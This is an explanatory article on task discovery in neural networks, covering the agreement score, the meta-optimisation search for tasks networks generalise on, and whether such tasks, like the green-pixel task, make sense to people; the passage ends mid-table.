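# Tasks that neural networks discover without labels, and whether people can recognise them

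## What does it mean for a network to discover a task without labels?

Task discovery is the search for ways to divide unlabelled data into categories that a neural network can learn and apply to new items. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) introduced the name in *Task Discovery* (2022). They fixed the network and searched for tasks, whereas engineers normally fix a task, such as telling animals from vehicles, and look for a network that does it well. They found many tasks, and most of the human categories they checked had no close counterpart among them.

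### Counting the tasks

In this literature, a task is any assignment of one label to each item in a dataset, even an arbitrary one. Sorting images into animals and vehicles is a task, and so is labelling each image by a coin toss. Atanov and colleagues write a task as a function τ: X → {0,1}, which gives every image in the set X a 0 or a 1.

Six pictures are enough to show the difficulty. The table gives four ways to label them.

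| Picture | Animal? | Orange? | On grass? | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. orange cat on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. white horse on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. orange bus on a road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D. white van on a road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E. white dog on a road | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F. orange tractor on grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the six pictures can take either label, so there are 2⁶ = 64 labellings. Two of them put all the pictures in one class, so they don't divide them. The other 62 form pairs that make the same division with the labels swapped, which leaves 31 divisions. The table shows four of these, so there are 27 more.

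There are 2ⁿ ways to give n items one of two labels, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two non-empty groups. Both counts grow exponentially with n. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Atanov and colleagues trained on 45,000 of them, which can be labelled in 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with 13,547 digits. The ten classes can be merged into two groups in only 511 ways.

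### Why the pictures do not settle the matter

Grouping similar things together requires deciding which similarities matter. If none matters more than another, and we just count how many of the possible groups two pictures share, every pair is equally similar. The cat and the horse are in the same group in 15 of the 31 possible divisions and in different groups in the other 16, and the same is true of the cat and the van and of every other pair.

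Satosi Watanabe published a general version of this in 1969 as the "theorem of the ugly duckling", since by such a count an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls that conclusion absurd and avoids it by weighting properties by their naturalness or importance. That seems right, but the weights have to come from something other than the count. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a theorem that covers both his duckling and Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word that fits green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise. In both puzzles the answer depends on which descriptions one treats as basic.

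Real datasets have the same problem. The photographs in CIFAR-100 have two sets of labels, one with 100 fine classes and one with 20 broad ones. Ma (2026), in *LevelFirst*, points out that a method that sees only the photographs must return the same division for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Labels can also differ in more than how fine they are. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, labelled one set of everyday photographs in four ways, by 64 activities, 19 locations, 20 moods and 6 times of day. None of these is the correct grouping until someone has a use in mind. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that for this reason nobody can judge a method of grouping data apart from its end use.

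### Networks, training and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In an image classifier, the input is the colour value of every pixel and the output is a label. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs a small batch of labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, one batch at a time.

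A network could do well on its training images simply by memorising them. Researchers therefore hold back some images, called the test data, and count the network's errors on them. A network that does well on new items is said to generalise. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) define the goal as a low probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn new item. The error rate on the test data is an estimate of that probability.

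Suppose we train a network on pictures A to D with the labels 1, 1, 0, 0 and then use it to label E and F. The rules "animal" and "on grass" both fit the four training labels, but they give opposite labels for the dog on the road and for the tractor on the grass. Two more rules also fit: "an animal on grass" labels both new pictures 0, and "an animal, or grass, or both" labels both 1. Every possible labelling of E and F is therefore consistent with the training data.

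Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that the same holds at any size. If m of n items have known labels and there are k possible labels, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit what is known, and each possible label for an unseen item appears in equally many of them. This is a simple form of a No Free Lunch theorem. Experience with earlier tasks does not solve this problem, because the same count applies when generalising from past tasks to the next one.

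A network's size does not rule out the senseless labellings either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained standard networks on them. One of these, a small version of the Inception design, reached 100% accuracy on the training images, as it did with the true labels. On test images it scored 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels with the same settings. So a network can fit essentially any task on its training images, and when researchers say that it "learns" some tasks and not others, they are referring to its accuracy on new images.

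### Inductive bias

A learner needs an inductive bias to choose between rules that fit its training examples equally well. The review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of this bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. "Bias" is a neutral term here, since a learner without any could only memorise.

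A bias can be a restriction, which makes some solutions impossible, or a preference, which favours some solutions without ruling any out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates a preference with curve fitting. Suppose a polynomial with many high powers of x is fitted to points on a straight line. Countless wiggly curves pass through all the points, but adding a penalty that grows with the power makes the fit a straight line. The polynomial can still represent the wiggly curves, so the penalty is a preference.

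Wilson thinks that a preference for simple solutions of this kind explains much of why large networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this type. They argue that established theorems link good generalisation to a simple class of candidate rules, and they know of no theorem that links it to the simplicity of a single rule, which can change with the language used to describe the rule. Task discovery produces examples of what the bias favours, which people can examine without first having to name the bias as a preference for simplicity or anything else.

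### Representations and linear classifiers

A network turns an image's pixels into intermediate lists of numbers before it computes the final label. Each list is a representation of the image, and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. The last step is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

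Sterkenburg and colleagues explain linear classifiers using mangoes. Each mango is scored from 0 to 1 for colour and for softness, which makes it a point in a square. A linear classifier is a straight line across the square, with good mangoes on one side and bad ones on the other. With hundreds of numbers instead of two, the line becomes a flat boundary in a space nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

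An encoder thus makes some tasks easy and others hard before anyone supplies a label. If it places animals in one region and vehicles in another, a single flat boundary separates them, while labels assigned by coin toss may need a very crooked one. Atanov and colleagues based their search on this, treating each flat boundary in the space of representations as a candidate task.

### Learning without labels

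Unsupervised learning uses only the inputs. Its classic form is clustering, and the best-known clustering method is k-means. It places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This produces numbered groups with no names. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) describes an example in which an algorithm divides unlabelled points into four regions and fixes the borders. The labels are used only after that, to name each region.

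Self-supervised learning also uses no human labels, but it trains the network towards a target derived from the data. One version hides part of an image and trains the network to fill in the gap. In text, the target can be the next word. People choose the training exercise but don't specify which categories the network should form.

Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method that alters each picture, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. Training makes the representations of two altered copies of one picture more similar and those of different pictures less similar. The choice of alterations favours some ways of sorting pictures over others. If a recoloured cat must have the same representation as the original, the representations become less useful for sorting cats into orange and white.

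*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) shows how differently two such networks can group the same images. The experiment used artificial scenes in which the shape, texture, colour and number of the objects vary independently, with ten options for each, so the images can be sorted in four equally valid ways. The researchers then ran k-means on the representations from existing networks. With DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on 142 million images, the clusters matched the shape labels for 98.1% of images and the colour labels for 11.6%, which is about chance. With MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, the clusters matched colour for 64.7% and shape for 13.5%. The two networks differ in their training images as well as their training exercise, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it does show that the natural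 grouping of a set of images depends on the network.

### Three questions to keep apart

Once an algorithm has produced a task, we can ask whether a network generalises on it, whether the task matches an existing set of human labels, and whether a person could learn or describe it. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one guarantees little about the others.

How well a network generalises on a discovered task is hard to measure, because nobody has the correct labels for new images. Atanov and colleagues instead measure how often two networks, trained separately on the same labels, agree on new images.

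Matching compares two lists of labels. Since discovered groups have no names, the scorer tries every pairing of groups with human classes and keeps the best, so with two classes even a worthless division scores at least 50%. A poor match is only weak evidence that a task is strange, because it may just mean that nobody had labelled that dataset that way. For example, some of the tasks that Atanov and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 seem to separate bluish pictures from orange ones, a difference that anyone can see but that the CIFAR-10 labels don't record.

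Only tests with human subjects can settle whether people can recognise a task. Recognising a task could mean understanding a short description of it or learning it from examples. Atanov and colleagues labelled each image by whether the green value of one fixed pixel was above a threshold. A network trained on these labels was right on 96% of test images, but they expect that a person who saw only the sorted images would find no pattern, even though the rule fits in a sentence. Since a task can have a short description and still be nearly impossible for people to learn from examples, anyone who calls a task "interpretable" should say which of the two they mean.

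### Why the answers matter

A system trained without labels has categories that nobody chose individually, whereas people who train a system with labels know which categories they asked for. Someone who tests the unlabelled system's representations only for "animal" and "vehicle" will miss any other division it has learned. Some of those divisions are worth knowing about. For example, Liu and colleagues had language models propose groupings for AI-generated portraits of people in various occupations, and the groupings showed that DALL·E 3 tended to give chief executives short, dark hair.

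A network can learn the wrong task even when the labels are good. From pictures A to D, it cannot determine whether its trainer meant "animal" or "on grass", and if its bias favours grass, the mistake goes unnoticed until it is tested on a picture such as a dog on a road. Atanov and colleagues deliberately created this situation with CIFAR-10. They divided the images so that a discovered task indicated the right group of classes during training and the wrong group in the test. Accuracy on the ten ordinary classes was 78% with a random division of the images and 41% with theirs, although they had not altered any pixels or labels.

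## How can we search for the tasks that a network generalises on?

Atanov and colleagues search for these tasks by scoring a candidate task on how consistently networks generalise from its labels, then adjusting the task in small steps to raise the score. Calculating the score takes most of the computation, and what it measures determines which tasks the search can find.

### The agreement score

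Atanov and colleagues score a task by how often two networks, trained separately on its labels, agree on new images, because an arbitrary task has no correct labels for those images. The networks will agree if the labels follow a rule that networks reliably learn, and otherwise only by chance.

They call the result the agreement score (AS) of the task τ:

AS(τ) = P[ f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂) ]

Here f(x; w) is the label, 0 or 1, that a network with weights w gives to image x. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from two separate training runs on the images labelled by τ, and x is a random test image. In practice one trains two networks and takes the fraction of test images on which they agree. With two classes, guessing would give 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1.

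Statisticians split test error into bias, which is how far the average prediction is from the true label, and variance, which is how much predictions from separate training runs vary around that average. The agreement score measures only variance, so it needs no test labels.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) had already compared pairs of networks in this way in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, and found that the rate at which the two disagree on unlabelled test images is a good estimate of their test error. They traced this to calibration, which means roughly that when 80% of such networks vote for a class, that class is right about 80% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is just when one would want the estimate, and that checking calibration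 on a new dataset requires labels. This objection matters less for task discovery, because Atanov and colleagues claim only that generalisation requires agreement, and don't use agreement to estimate accuracy on existing labels.

### What a high score guarantees

Imagine training a great many networks on τ and letting them vote on each test image. Call the winning labels the majority labels, and let h be any labelling of the test images whatsoever. Atanov and colleagues prove that

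accuracy on the majority labels ≥ AS(τ) ≥ 2 × (accuracy on h) − 1

where "accuracy" is the average over all the trained networks.

The left-hand inequality holds because no labelling of the test images gives the networks a higher average accuracy than the majority labels, since the majority label for each image is the one that most networks give. If we use one trained network's answers as the labels, the average accuracy of the other networks is their rate of agreement with that network, so it can't exceed their accuracy on the majority labels.

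The right-hand inequality follows from counting mistakes. If two networks each disagree with h on 10% of the images, then the images where either network disagrees with h make up at most 20% of the total. On the rest, which is at least 80%, both networks give the same label as h and therefore agree with each other.

Suppose, for example, that each network gives the majority answer on every image with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two networks both give the majority answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both give the other answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the agreement score is 0.82. The accuracy on the majority labels is 0.9, and twice that minus one is 0.8, so the inequalities become 0.9 ≥ 0.82 ≥ 0.8.

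A measured score, AS, also bounds the accuracy on the majority labels, which must lie between AS and (1 + AS)/2. For example, a score of 0.85 means that this accuracy is between 0.85 and 0.925.

This accuracy is a best case, because the guarantee covers the labels that most of the networks would predict, which may not be the intended ones. If the intended test labels are the exact opposite of the majority labels, two networks can agree on every image and be wrong on every image. Something close to this happened when Atanov and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 so that a discovered task misled the network. Separately trained networks still mostly agreed with one another, even where their accuracy was no better than chance. A high agreement score is therefore necessary for generalisation but doesn't establish it.

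### Does the score separate sensible tasks from senseless ones?

Atanov and colleagues first checked the score on tasks they already knew to be human-labelled or random. For the human-labelled tasks, they drew 20 at random from the 126 ways to split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. For comparison, they made 20 tasks by giving each image a random label that stayed fixed throughout training. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, for 100 passes over 45,000 images, which was long enough to reach zero training error on all 40 tasks. They then measured agreement on another 5,000 images.

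The human-labelled tasks scored around 0.85 and the random ones close to 0.5. The gap also appeared with two other network architectures.

The random labellings are a fair sample of all possible tasks, so their low scores suggest that high-scoring tasks are a small minority. Twenty draws can't show how small, because even if all of them score low, one can be 95% confident only that the share of high-scoring tasks is below about 14%. There are so many possible labellings that even if only one in a trillion scored high, the number of high-scoring tasks would have more than 13,500 digits, though random sampling would almost never find one.

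With fewer training images, the human-labelled tasks scored lower, because the data constrain the networks less, but the random-labelled tasks scored higher. Atanov and colleagues suggest that with very little data and random labels, the networks hardly move from their starting weights, so they stay similar for reasons unrelated to the images. A high score from a tiny dataset is therefore weak evidence of a real pattern, although the two groups of tasks remained distinguishable at the sizes tested.

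They also asked where the disagreement comes from. Two training runs can differ in their starting weights, the order in which they see the images, and tiny variations in a graphics processor's parallel arithmetic. With all three fixed, the two runs produce the same network and the score is 1 for any task, however senseless. Letting any one of them vary was enough to bring back the gap between human and random labels, so the choice among them doesn't much matter. Even when only the arithmetic varies, two networks trained on random labels end up giving different answers to new images, although they start with identical weights and see identical batches in the same order.

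### Turning the score into a search

We can't find these tasks by scoring every labelling, because each score requires training two networks and there are 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ labellings. Each label is also either 0 or 1, so there is no gradient to follow towards better tasks.

Atanov and colleagues get a slope by using a network to produce the labels. This task network takes an image and outputs the probability that the image's label is 1. A small change in the network's weights, θ, makes a small change in the labels. Zhang and colleagues showed that a large enough network can fit any labelling of a training set, so in principle this method excludes no tasks. In practice, the task network's design influences which tasks the search reaches, and Atanov and colleagues later use this to steer the search.

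The search then runs as two nested loops. The inner loop trains two fresh networks on the task network's current labels. The outer loop changes θ so that the next two networks will agree more. To find the right change, the algorithm must compute how the final agreement depends on the labels. Each training step is ordinary arithmetic on the weights and labels, so the algorithm can use the chain rule of calculus to trace the agreement back through every step to the labels, and from there to θ. Researchers call this unrolling the inner loop, and they use the term meta-optimisation for optimising one training process with another.

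Unrolling 100 full passes through the data would take far too much memory and time, so the search uses a version of the score that needs less of both.

| | Full score | Score used in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 100 passes through the images | 50 steps |
| Labels for the two networks | 0 or 1 | probabilities |
| Measure of agreement | same answer or not | cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the two outputs diverge |
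| Training algorithm | Adam | plain gradient descent on small batches |

The search uses probabilities and cross-entropy because calculus works on quantities that vary smoothly. Plain gradient descent uses less memory than Adam, a popular refinement of it, and Atanov and colleagues found it more stable here. They also reduced memory use by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. With both measures, the search for ResNet-18 fits on one A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

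Training takes only 50 steps of 512 images each. This uses 25,600 of the 45,000 available images, so neither network trains on the same image twice. The algorithm can therefore compare the two networks' answers on each new batch just before training on it, which makes the batch test data as well as training data.

Atanov and colleagues computed both the shortened and the full score for a range of tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in exactly the same order. They also found that human-labelled and random-labelled tasks separate early in training, well within the 50 steps. An optimiser could still drift towards tasks that do well only on the shortened score. Evaluating the finished tasks with the full score is a better check for this, and they scored high on that as well.

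### Finding many different tasks

The search described so far returns a single task. Running it again from another starting point didn't help much, because in preliminary experiments the repeated runs produced similar tasks or even the same one. Atanov and colleagues therefore added a penalty for similarity. They define the similarity of two tasks as the fraction of images to which both give the same label, or the fraction to which they give opposite labels if that is larger, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout doesn't change a division. It runs from 0.5 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. The search then maximises

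(average AS over the set of tasks) − λ × (similarity penalty)

where the number λ sets how much difference counts relative to agreement.

Training a separate network for every task would take a lot of compute, so all the tasks share one encoder. It gives each image x a representation e(x) of d numbers, and each task is a flat boundary, or hyperplane, through the origin of that space. Atanov and colleagues train the encoder so that every boundary through the origin should give a high-scoring task, which is a much stronger requirement than finding a few good boundaries.

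For the similarity penalty they use what they call a uniformity loss:

L = log E[ exp( α · cos(e(x₁), e(x₂)) ) ]

The cosine compares the directions of the representations of two random training images, E averages over pairs of images, and α is a constant. The loss is large when many representations point in nearly the same direction, and it falls as their directions spread evenly over a sphere.

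An even spread makes tasks different. Any plane through the centre of a ball cuts it into halves, so each task has about as many 0s as 1s. Two perpendicular planes cut it into four equal parts, and the two tasks give the same label on two of them, so their similarity is 0.5, the smallest possible. If the planes met at 60 degrees, the tasks would match on two thirds of the images. An even spread also rules out the useless task that gives every image the same label. That task has a perfect agreement score, but when the images surround the centre, no plane through it can leave them all on one side.

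One round of the outer loop goes like this:

1. Pick one boundary at random from d boundaries that are perpendicular to each other. These boundaries never change.
2. Start two networks with fresh random weights.
3. Take a new batch of images. Record how much the two networks' outputs differ on it and how evenly the encoder spreads it.
4. Label the batch with the encoder and the chosen boundary, and train each of the two networks on it for one step.
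5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 50 times, stopping early if the agreement stays above 0.6 for more than three steps in a row.
6. Change the encoder's weights slightly, in the direction that increases both the agreement and the evenness of the spread.

The boundaries stay fixed, and training changes where the encoder places the images relative to them. Training uses only d boundaries, but Atanov and colleagues found that other, randomly chosen boundaries then also give high-scoring tasks. To handle more than two classes, the method divides the space into equal wedges, and they used this to find ten-way divisions of CIFAR-10.

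The weight λ balances how well the tasks score against how different they are from one another. With λ at zero, the best solution is to repeat one excellent task. With a very large λ, the tasks would all be different, but some would have to score badly because the number of high-scoring tasks is limited. The trade-off was mild for ResNet-18, where average agreement mostly stayed high even when similarity was close to its minimum. However, λ had to be set by hand for each architecture, with values of 0.66, 5 and 100 for the three tested.

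### What turned up on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, the representation had 32 numbers. The search took about 24 hours. Atanov and colleagues then extracted 32 tasks from the finished encoder, one for each of 32 perpendicular boundaries. The average similarity between pairs of tasks was 0.51, barely above the minimum of 0.5. When they trained networks fully on these tasks, the agreement scores were about as high as those for human-labelled tasks. The same photographs can therefore be divided in dozens of nearly unrelated ways on which the same network generalises consistently, and the usual class labels are only one source of such divisions.

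Many of the tasks that the researchers display seem to rest on colour, such as the division into bluish and orange pictures. They arrived at that description by looking at the images afterwards, since the search produces labels without explanations. They displayed the images that the task network was most confident about, which makes any pattern look clearer than it would in a random sample. The colour tasks in the main figure also come from a smaller encoder with d = 8, and the patterns became harder to see at larger d. On the project page, they show another batch of tasks with scores of about 0.88 and expect visitors to do no better than guessing on them. When the encoder received representations from a contrastive network instead of raw pixels, the tasks seemed to depend less on colour and more on the kind of object.

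Atanov and colleagues also tested the discovered tasks on unfamiliar images, by training pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and comparing their answers on random noise and on other datasets, including satellite photographs, textures and house numbers. With ResNet-18, agreement on the discovered tasks stayed almost the same throughout, while agreement on human-labelled tasks varied. They take this to mean that the discovered tasks use patterns that depend less on the kind of image, which is consistent with the tasks relying on colour. Agreement doesn't imply correctness, since two networks can reliably give the same answer to whether a square of noise is more like the blue pictures or the orange ones, a question with no correct answer.

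Atanov and colleagues repeated the search on Tiny ImageNet, a scaled-down version of the large photograph collection ImageNet. All the discovered tasks scored above 0.8, but the human-labelled ones scored below 0.65. The researchers think this is because Tiny ImageNet has many closely related classes, and a random split often puts similar classes on opposite sides. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes, so a random split of them is still easy to learn.

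### Untrained networks do nearly as well

A task can get a high agreement score even when its labels come from an untrained network. Atanov and colleagues labelled images using the outputs of a ResNet-18 with random starting weights. Such a network usually gives nearly every image the same label, so they ranked the images by its raw output and labelled the upper half 1 and the lower half 0. When they trained other networks on these labels, the agreement score was about 0.85, similar to the scores for the human-labelled tasks and the tasks from the search.

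This is consistent with the low scores of random labels. Labels assigned by coin toss don't depend on the image, so two near-identical photographs can get opposite labels. A random network's labels are also arbitrary, but it computes them from the pixels by a rule that need not be complicated, and similar images will usually produce similar outputs.

There is independent evidence that such rules tend to be simple. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave small networks random weights and measured the complexity of their outputs over a grid of inputs, for example by how rapidly the output varies and how well it compresses. With ReLU, the standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, virtually all the random networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its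 output, reduced the complexity further. With other components, such as the S-shaped tanh function, more depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex. Teney and colleagues also built a network without any preference for simplicity, and its random functions looked like white noise. ResNet-18 has both ReLU and residual connections, so it is plausible that the labels for photographs also come from a simple function of the kind that the networks trained on them already tend to compute before training. This is an inference, because the experiments used far smaller networks and mostly two-dimensional inputs.

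That would also explain why Atanov and colleagues say their result holds for the usual starting weights but not for arbitrary ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes how much the scale of the weights can matter. The experiment drew a hundred million sets of random weights for tanh networks that compute yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. Most of the 2¹²⁸ such functions are complicated. With small weights, simple functions came up often enough to make up for their rarity. With weights eight times as large, complicated functions dominated.

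Networks can learn useful representations by imitating untrained ones. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), student networks learned to imitate the outputs of untrained teachers, without labels or altered copies of the images. Linear classifiers then did markedly better on the students' representations than on the teachers', and what the students had learned carried over to other tasks. The paper attributes this to the training process rather than to any knowledge in the teacher. Similarly, a task can have a high agreement score even if nothing meaningful went into its labels.

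A random network already gives a task that scores 0.85, so the main benefit of a 24-hour search is that it finds tasks that differ more from each other. The average similarity was 0.68 among 32 tasks from random networks, against 0.51 among the discovered ones. Atanov and colleagues also tried drawing random networks one after another and keeping a task only if its similarity to every task already kept was below 0.55. The number of networks they had to draw soon became impractical, and the tasks they kept scored somewhat lower than those from the search.

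### Missing tasks and cheaper searches

Atanov and colleagues don't claim to have found every high-scoring task, and their search missed most of their own human-labelled tasks, which score high on CIFAR-10. The shared encoder is another limitation, because there may be no arrangement of the images in which the flat boundaries give all the high-scoring tasks and no others. A task's absence from the results is therefore only weak evidence that a network couldn't learn it.

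A varied collection of rules also doesn't show which one is wanted. In 2024 Atanov, Benoit and colleagues studied methods that train several classifiers to differ from each other, to help them handle data unlike the training data. They found that success depends not only on variety but also on the learning algorithm and the unlabelled images used.

The other limit is the amount of computation the search needs. A search on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, takes a day on one processor, which is manageable. But every outer step trains two networks from scratch, and this takes much more computation with larger images and datasets. When Atanov and colleagues wanted a high-scoring task for the full ImageNet, they took one from an untrained network.

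Later work at EPFL, *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (Gadetsky and Brbić, 2023), made the search much faster by training only linear classifiers on fixed representations from existing networks, instead of training whole networks. The chain rule therefore has to pass through only one layer. The paper also uses test error as the objective instead of agreement. Atanov and colleagues had pointed out that one could optimise accuracy directly, but would then have to choose labels for the test images too. In Gadetsky and Brbić's method, the task encoder labels both the training and test images.

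*Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) developed this approach further with a method called TURTLE, which uses the same images to train and evaluate the linear classifiers. Once a classifier fits those images as well as it can, a small shift in its weights hardly changes the error, so the algorithm can skip the slow calculation of how the labels affected the training. TURTLE ran more than ten times faster than the 2023 method and took less than five minutes on ImageNet, starting from precomputed representations.

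They also worked out what kind of labelling such a search prefers. For a linear classifier that separates two groups, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest item. If w is the weight vector of the classifier with the widest margin, scaled in the standard way, that margin equals 1/‖w‖. Gadetsky and colleagues show that after many training steps

search loss ≥ g × ‖w‖²

where g is a positive factor that depends on the labelling and on the length of training. A low loss thus calls for a small ‖w‖, which means a wide margin. The search looks for places where the data have a wide empty gap and puts the boundary there. The proof assumes two classes, labels that a flat boundary can produce, and the same images for training and testing, and its authors call the result "rather informal". It is still a more explicit account of what a search favours than anything available for the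 2022 method, where the inner networks learn from raw pixels.

Putting every item into one group gives the widest gap, so both methods add a term that rewards using all the classes. They also address a somewhat different question from that of Atanov and colleagues. Fixed representations already reflect the data and training task that shaped them, so the search finds divisions that those representations make easy, not those that an architecture would learn from scratch. Gadetsky and colleagues kept their task encoder simple for a related reason, citing the 2022 results as a warning that a deeper encoder may find tasks based on accidental patterns in the data.

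Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, kept the task encoder but replaced the agreement score with the joint probability that a model assigns to a whole set of answers. They ran into the same collapse, because a model assigns a higher probability to an answer it has already seen many times, and they prevented it with the same kind of reward for using every answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search that doesn't use gradients. Finding the best set of labels exactly is infeasible for more than about a thousand examples, so the search labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions this causes, and then accepts or rejects the change.

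## Should we expect such tasks to make sense to people?

A network may generalise on a task that makes no sense to people. Networks do well on most categories that people have labelled for them, such as animals, vehicles, handwritten digits and faces, and no better than guessing on labels assigned by coin toss. But these results don't show that every task on which networks generalise resembles a human category.

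This argument reverses an implication. The evidence supports the claim that networks usually generalise on human-labelled tasks, but the conclusion depends on the converse, that a task resembles a human-labelled one if networks generalise on it. Networks could also generalise on many tasks that look nothing like those people label. The evidence is also one-sided, because engineers have rarely trained networks on anything except labels that somebody wanted and labels assigned by coin toss.

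A weaker version of the argument holds. Separately trained networks agree with each other on human-labelled tasks and not on random ones, so a high agreement score makes a task more likely to be a human one. How much more likely depends on how many other tasks score highly. If CIFAR-10 had only a thousand high-scoring tasks, the 511 ways to merge its ten classes into two groups could be about half of them, but if it has trillions, those 511 are a tiny fraction.

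### A task that depends on one pixel

Atanov and colleagues built one such task by hand, which they call the "green pixel task". As mentioned earlier, it labels each CIFAR-10 image by whether the green value of one fixed pixel is above a threshold, which they set so that half of the images fall on each side.

The agreement score was about 0.98 and the test accuracy 0.96, whereas the human-labelled tasks on the same dataset had agreement scores of around 0.85. The networks must also have made mostly the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 4% of the images and they disagree on only 2%, both must be wrong on about 3%. These may well be images whose green value is close to the threshold.

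High accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network uses the rule. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network could do fairly well by judging the colour of the whole area. Atanov and colleagues therefore ran two checks on the trained network:

- They replaced every pixel except the chosen one with random noise. Accuracy stayed almost the same, although a person would see only static.
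- They gave the chosen pixel a random value and left the rest of the image alone. Accuracy fell to 0.5, which is chance, although a person would hardly notice the change.

The pixel is therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's answers. The network has learned the actual rule and generalises by any statistical standard.

One such task is enough to refute the claim that everything a network generalises on is recognisable from examples. It doesn't show how common such tasks are, but a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 tasks of this form, six times the number of two-way groupings of the classes. Many of them would be near-duplicates, since neighbouring pixels are alike. Atanov and colleagues tested only one, though nothing about the pixel they used seems special.

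### Do human categories have any advantage?

In the comparisons so far, discovered tasks scored about as high as human-labelled ones on CIFAR-10 and clearly higher on Tiny ImageNet. These results don't suggest that networks generalise best on human-labelled tasks, though that could still be true.

The Tiny ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of its "human-labelled" tasks is a random division of the dataset's 200 classes into two groups. People recognise the individual classes but have no concept that covers a random hundred of them. A more natural division, such as living things against manufactured ones, would keep similar classes together and might score much higher. The CIFAR-10 comparison has a milder form of the same problem. Its ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so "animal or vehicle" isn't among the 126 five-against-five splits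 that the researchers sampled from. These results show that building a task out of human classes doesn't guarantee it a high score, but they provide less evidence about the categories that people actually use.

The discovered tasks also kept their scores better on images from other datasets, with both ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron, a plain network not designed specifically for images. But as Atanov and colleagues point out, labels made from CIFAR-10 classes depend on objects that some of the other datasets don't contain. CLEVR, for example, consists of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, with no animals or vehicles, but a task based on colour still applies to them. This makes colour a more dependable basis for consistent answers, but "animal" can still be a good concept even though it doesn't apply to a picture of a cube.

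Atanov and colleagues conclude that human-labelled tasks are a small subset of the tasks with high agreement scores. In their view, the discovered tasks reflect the statistical patterns in the images and the inductive biases of the learning algorithm, neither of which has to match human perception. Finding tasks that make more sense to people requires adding constraints that the usual architectures lack.

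### Which of two coinciding tasks does a network learn?

A more direct way to test for an advantage is to train a network on images where a human-labelled task and a discovered one give identical labels, and then test it on images where they differ. Atanov and colleagues did this by choosing which images went into training, which they call an adversarial split. Suppose the human-labelled task is "vehicle or animal" and the discovered one separates bluish pictures from orange ones. The images then fall into four cells:

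| | Bluish picture | Orange picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle** | training | test |
| **Animal** | test | training |

Every training image is a bluish vehicle or an orange animal, so the rules "vehicle" and "bluish" both fit all the labels. In the test set the two rules always disagree. A network that had learned "vehicle" would score close to 100% on the human labels there, and one that had learned "bluish" would score close to zero. The discovered tasks are nearly unrelated to the human-labelled ones, so each of the four combinations of labels covers roughly a quarter of the images, and the training and test sets are about the same size.

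Across 24 pairs of tasks, networks were far less accurate on the human labels than the same networks were with a random split. Their answers tended to match the discovered task instead.

A two-way task can't match all the labels when there are more than two classes. In the ten-class CIFAR-10 split described earlier, it could only indicate the right group of classes during training, and it indicated the wrong group in the test set. A network could use the task to narrow ten classes to five before telling those five apart. The table shows the CIFAR-10 result alongside those for two other datasets.

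| Dataset and human task | Source of the second task | Random split | Adversarial split |
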